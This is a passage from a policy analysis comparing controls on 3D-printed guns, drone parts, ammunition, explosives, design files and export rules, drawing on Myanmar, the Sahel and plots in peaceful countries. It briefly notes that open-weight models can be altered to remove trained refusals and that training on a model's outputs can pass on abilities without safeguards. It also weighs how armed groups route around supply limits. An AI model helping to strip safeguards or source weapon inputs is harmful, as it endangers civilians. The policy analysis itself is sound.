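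None of these layers applies to an open-weight model. A group that runs one on its own computer has no account for a company to monitor or close, and it can alter the model, including its trained refusals. Open-weight models are also good enough for much of the work, since compact models did about as well as much larger ones on simple mechanical designs. OpenAI bans customers from using its models' answers to train rival models, partly because such training can pass on abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic has a similar ban, but each company can enforce its ban only against the users it catches.

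Company safeguards matter most against lone attackers in peaceful countries, who tend to use the most convenient chatbot and so leave a record. Even perfect refusals would change little for an organised group with offline tools, because AI gave beginners only weak help with hands-on work in the Boston trial.

### Design files

Laws on design files differ mainly in whether they punish people who share a file or anyone who has one. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital gun files to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. New South Wales punishes possession of a digital gun blueprint with up to 14 years in prison. Paterson and Khalil list Australia and the United Kingdom among the countries that have criminalised both printed guns and their blueprints. Britain acted later than New South Wales. The Conversation's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*, written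 after Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran, still described British controls on sharing the files as a proposal.

Under a law against possessing gun files, police can charge someone as soon as they find a file on a computer, before any gun exists. A law against sharing the files applies to suppliers and not to people who are only curious. American legislators have to consider the constitutional protection of speech, and courts have not settled how far it covers gun files. British and Australian legislators face no comparable limit.

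Large file-sharing sites are the nearest thing to a chokepoint. After pressure from the US government, Thingiverse, the largest of them, began using AI to scan uploads and remove banned designs. Smaller sites and private chat groups are harder to police. Everytown cites 2,100 online locations for gun files, so a campaign that closed 95 percent of them would leave 105. A gunmaker needs only one, and no website can remove a file already saved on a memory stick.

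These laws would have little direct effect on a militia in the jungle, which is already breaking more serious ones. They might affect it indirectly, because hobbyists in richer countries test the designs and helped fighters in Myanmar fix faults. Scaring off those volunteers could slow new designs, but good existing ones would stay in circulation. Possession laws also threaten researchers, journalists and museum staff with prison unless legislators exempt them.

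### Ammunition and explosives

Cartridges and detonators are better targets for controls than printers or files because they come from specialised factories. Shortages of ammunition or gunpowder have already hampered Myanmar's resistance in Sagaing and at Falam. Controls were only one cause of these shortages, along with the army's blockade and the fighters' poverty.

Detonators and bulk chemicals need different controls. The detonators that Yemeni forces seized in 2021 fit in one shipment, while the charges for them would have required many containers of chemicals. Patrols can easily miss detonators, but few factories make them, so governments could require those factories to mark each batch and record its buyer. The chemicals are bulky enough for inspectors to find, but they have many lawful uses, and customs officers cannot open every container.

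Since 2014 the European Union has restricted chemicals that people can turn into explosives, and it tightened the rules in 2021. Sellers may not supply the most dangerous ones to the public without a licence and must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such rules suit countries where shops are registered and police act on reports. In Mali or Burkina Faso, strict limits on agricultural or mining chemicals would burden farmers and gold miners, and some of the trade would move to smugglers.

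Fighters can also capture ammunition instead of buying it, as jihadists in the central Sahel appear to do. Better locks, guards and inventories at army depots would cut off part of that supply without burdening civilians. They would not protect ammunition at remote posts that insurgents overrun, and commanders who sell ammunition will resist keeping honest records.

### Drone parts and print shops

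China's restrictions on drone parts are the clearest test of supply limits in a civil war. They helped double the price of a farm drone in Myanmar.

A group can recover some of that loss through accuracy, because guidance software that doubles the hit rate offsets a doubling of the price. Supply limits therefore work best before a group has accurate drones and become less effective as guidance gets cheaper.

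Manufacturers could also verify their buyers and subcontractors and record what they transferred and when, as Grand-Clément and Reinertsen recommend. They warn that long, fragmented supply chains make it hard to know who produces what and who can see the files. The components on the boat seized off Yemen had the same problem because many had passed through several sellers, and even a careful manufacturer can seldom vouch for buyers that far down the chain.

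Controls could also apply to commercial print shops. The Conversation proposes that they keep verifiable records of every job and put serial numbers or digital watermarks into critical drone parts. This would be most useful for metal parts, because metal printers are expensive and few workshops own one. A group that needs plastic parts can buy its own desktop printer. The rule would burden small shops most, since they have no compliance staff and may not recognise a military part when a customer uploads one. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen recommend training and practical guidance for such companies, and prosecution of those that break the rules. In a recent case, a 3D-printing company sent technical data to several countries without authorisation.

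### Drones that identify themselves

Paterson and Khalil's March 2026 proposals are for countries at peace, where extremists' drone plots have so far mostly failed. Police in Queensland arrested seven people in November 2025 who allegedly had 20 kilograms of explosives, home-made guns and a bomb mounted on a drone. A month earlier, Belgian authorities foiled a suspected jihadist plot to attack politicians with a drone.

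Their first proposal is for countries to set up national task forces of police, aviation regulators and intelligence services, similar to the US Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task forces would test counter-drone equipment for use in cities, where a jammer may disrupt emergency radios and a falling drone may hit a crowd, and share their results with one another.

A task force can settle who is responsible for responding but cannot protect every possible target. Each detection system covers a small area, and a plotter who finds a stadium defended can choose a street market. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and people near a jammer could lose phone service. Australia allows jammers only under narrow exemptions, partly to limit such disruption.

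Paterson and Khalil also want governments to make built-in safety features a condition of sale for drones. Geofencing software keeps a drone out of forbidden places, and remote identification makes it broadcast its identity and location. Customs would treat drones without these features as contraband.

Requiring drones to identify themselves helps by narrowing the search for hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near an airport in a year, one is hostile, and 95 percent of the innocent pilots comply. If the hostile drone does not identify itself, guards have to consider about 51 unidentified drones instead of all 1,000. The benefit depends on widespread compliance and careless attackers, because an attacker with a registered drone would blend in with everyone else.

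Recent experience with drone identification is discouraging. In 2024, when the US drone identification rule took full effect, authorities recorded about 350 drone intrusions over 100 American military sites and could not identify the operators. Some users disable the safety features, and home-built drones may not have them.

DJI, a Chinese manufacturer with around 70 percent of the world's consumer drone market, has unusual influence over the outcome. In November 2025 it announced that it would replace geofencing that blocks flights with warnings to pilots. The United States then moved to ban sales of its new products, but the move does not bind other countries and leaves American police and rescue services, many of which fly DJI drones, looking for replacements. Paterson and Khalil conclude that the United States, the European Union, Australia and Japan should adopt common standards, so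 that DJI would lose several large markets if it refused to comply. Without coordination, manufacturers can design for the least demanding country and sell online everywhere else.

The third proposal is for governments to keep a shared list of banned files for printing drone parts, and to work with file-sharing sites and printer makers to block them. Paterson and Khalil want the list kept narrow, since most printed drone parts are harmless and broad rules would alienate hobbyists. But a narrow list is easy to evade. Exact matching misses altered copies, while matching by shape would also block harmless parts. The list would also be a library of weapon parts, so partner governments would have to guard it well.

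None of the three proposals would help much in a war zone. Fighters in Myanmar or the Sahel have no reason to fly an identifiable drone, and an army under attack treats every unknown drone as hostile anyway.

### What international rules miss

Three international agreements cover parts of this trade, but none was written for groups that download a file and print the object at home.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its list covers certain advanced 3D printers, their lasers and metal powders. It also covers "technical data", such as build files, and "technical assistance", such as training, for listed items. Another clause lets members control unlisted goods that could help make military equipment in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. The Houthis are under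 such an embargo, but the Security Council has never imposed one on Myanmar.

The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 members and regulates international transfers of conventional arms, ammunition and parts. The treaty covers parts because exporters could otherwise avoid it by shipping weapons in pieces. It does not cover manufacture or digital files. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen point out that sending a file is now a similar way around the treaty, and suggest that members use the treaty's meetings to discuss the gap.

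Every UN member has made a political but not legally binding commitment, under the UN Programme of Action on small arms, to fight the illicit trade and control production. The programme does not mention 3D printing, but a recent review conference set up a group of technical experts to consider how the programme and the related agreement on tracing weapons should cover it.

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen find four main gaps:

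- Export lists omit the cheap printers that armed groups actually use, because controls on them would hit schools, companies and hobbyists.
- Members do not always agree on updates. The EU's own list is now broader than Wassenaar's because of political deadlock, so companies face different rules in different countries.
- Guidance on digital transfers is not binding, and governments read it differently. It is often unclear how the rules treat a file saved on a cloud server abroad.
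- Few states belong to the export-control groups, which leaves the others out of the exchange of experience.

The last gap matters most in Myanmar. China, the main source of drones for both sides there, is not a member of Wassenaar.

Better rules on files would mainly affect companies, which have lawyers, servers and licences to lose. They could stop a defence contractor from emailing the design of a missile part to the wrong customer, but a volunteer who sends a drone casing file to a friend over an encrypted app creates no customs record. Stricter rules would also add paperwork for universities and small engineering firms, so Grand-Clément and Reinertsen suggest scaling controls to the risk of each part and user instead of regulating the whole technology uniformly.

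### Controls that also disarm a resistance

Grand-Clément and Reinertsen treat a challenge to the state's monopoly on force as one of the risks of 3D printing. In Myanmar, the state is an army that overthrew an elected government and bombs villages. A student who joined a militia in Sagaing did so to challenge that monopoly. Someone who supports that cause can object that every control on cheap weapons helps the generals.

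Evidence supports the objection. A government can buy from other governments, and Myanmar's army bought heavily from Russia and China. The resistance had no state sponsor and bought from shops. Restrictions on ordinary goods therefore hurt the weaker side more, as China's restrictions did. The exceptions in AI companies' policies also favor governments, because they are open to approved governments and partners but not to a militia.

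Supporters of controls can reply that the open market also armed the generals. The army bought its farm drones from the same country as the resistance did, and within about a year it was winning back towns. Nobody can make a gun file or a cheap drone that works only for democrats. The goods that helped Myanmar's resistance also reach the Islamic State and Mexican cartels, whose victims have as strong a claim to protection.

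Unlike a free market, export controls also let a government refuse a licence to one buyer and grant it to another, so it could supply a resistance movement openly and answer for the decision. This advantage is limited because governments choose whom to arm based on their own interests. The United Arab Emirates reportedly armed Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, while no government gave Myanmar's People's Defence Forces comparable help.

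The objection is therefore strongest against supply limits that fall on only one side of a war. Limits on both sides would also cover jet fuel, aircraft parts and the paramotors that the army flies over villages. Restricting these would probably save more civilians than restricting drones, since aircraft have killed far more people there. The Arms Trade Treaty already forbids its members to sell arms that they know would be used in crimes against humanity. China is a member, but Russia is not. The objection is much weaker against drone identification in Sydney or a chatbot's refusal to help plan an attack in Ohio, where citizens can vote their government out.

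### The controls compared

The table below ranks the controls by their likely effect on insurgents. The third column gives their effect on lone attackers and small cells in peaceful countries, and the ranking for that group would be different.

| Control | Effect on insurgents | Effect on small cells | What a group can use instead | Who else pays | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
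| Controls on cartridges, gunpowder and detonators, and better-guarded army depots | Large | Moderate | Captured or smuggled stock, dangerous home production | Miners, hunters, farmers | Moderate: shortages hurt Myanmar's fighters, but controls were only one cause |
| Export limits on drones and parts | Moderate, and likely to fade | Small | Other sellers, parts in place of whole drones, more accurate drones | Farmers, resistance movements | Moderate: prices roughly doubled in Myanmar, for several reasons |
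| Customer checks by parts sellers and print shops | Small | Small to moderate | Careless sellers, home printers | Small firms | Weak: inferred from American rules on kit sellers |
| Safeguards on company-run AI models | Small | Moderate | Open-weight models | Lawful gunmakers, some engineers | Weak: companies have measured refusals, not effects on attacks |
| Printer blocking | Small | Small to moderate | Older printers, machine tools | Hobbyists, makers of mechanical parts | Weak: no sales ban is in force yet |
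| Safety features built into drones | Very small | Moderate | Altered or home-built drones | Hobbyists, manufacturers | Weak: many intruders remain unidentified |
| Laws on design files | Very small | Small | Copies already downloaded | Researchers, journalists, hobbyists | Weak: no measured effect on gunmaking |
| Export rules on digital files | Very small | Very small | Private messages | Universities, engineering firms | Weak: enforcement has reached companies, not armed groups |
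| National counter-drone task forces | None in foreign wars | Moderate | Undefended targets | Taxpayers, people near jammers | Weak: the model is new |
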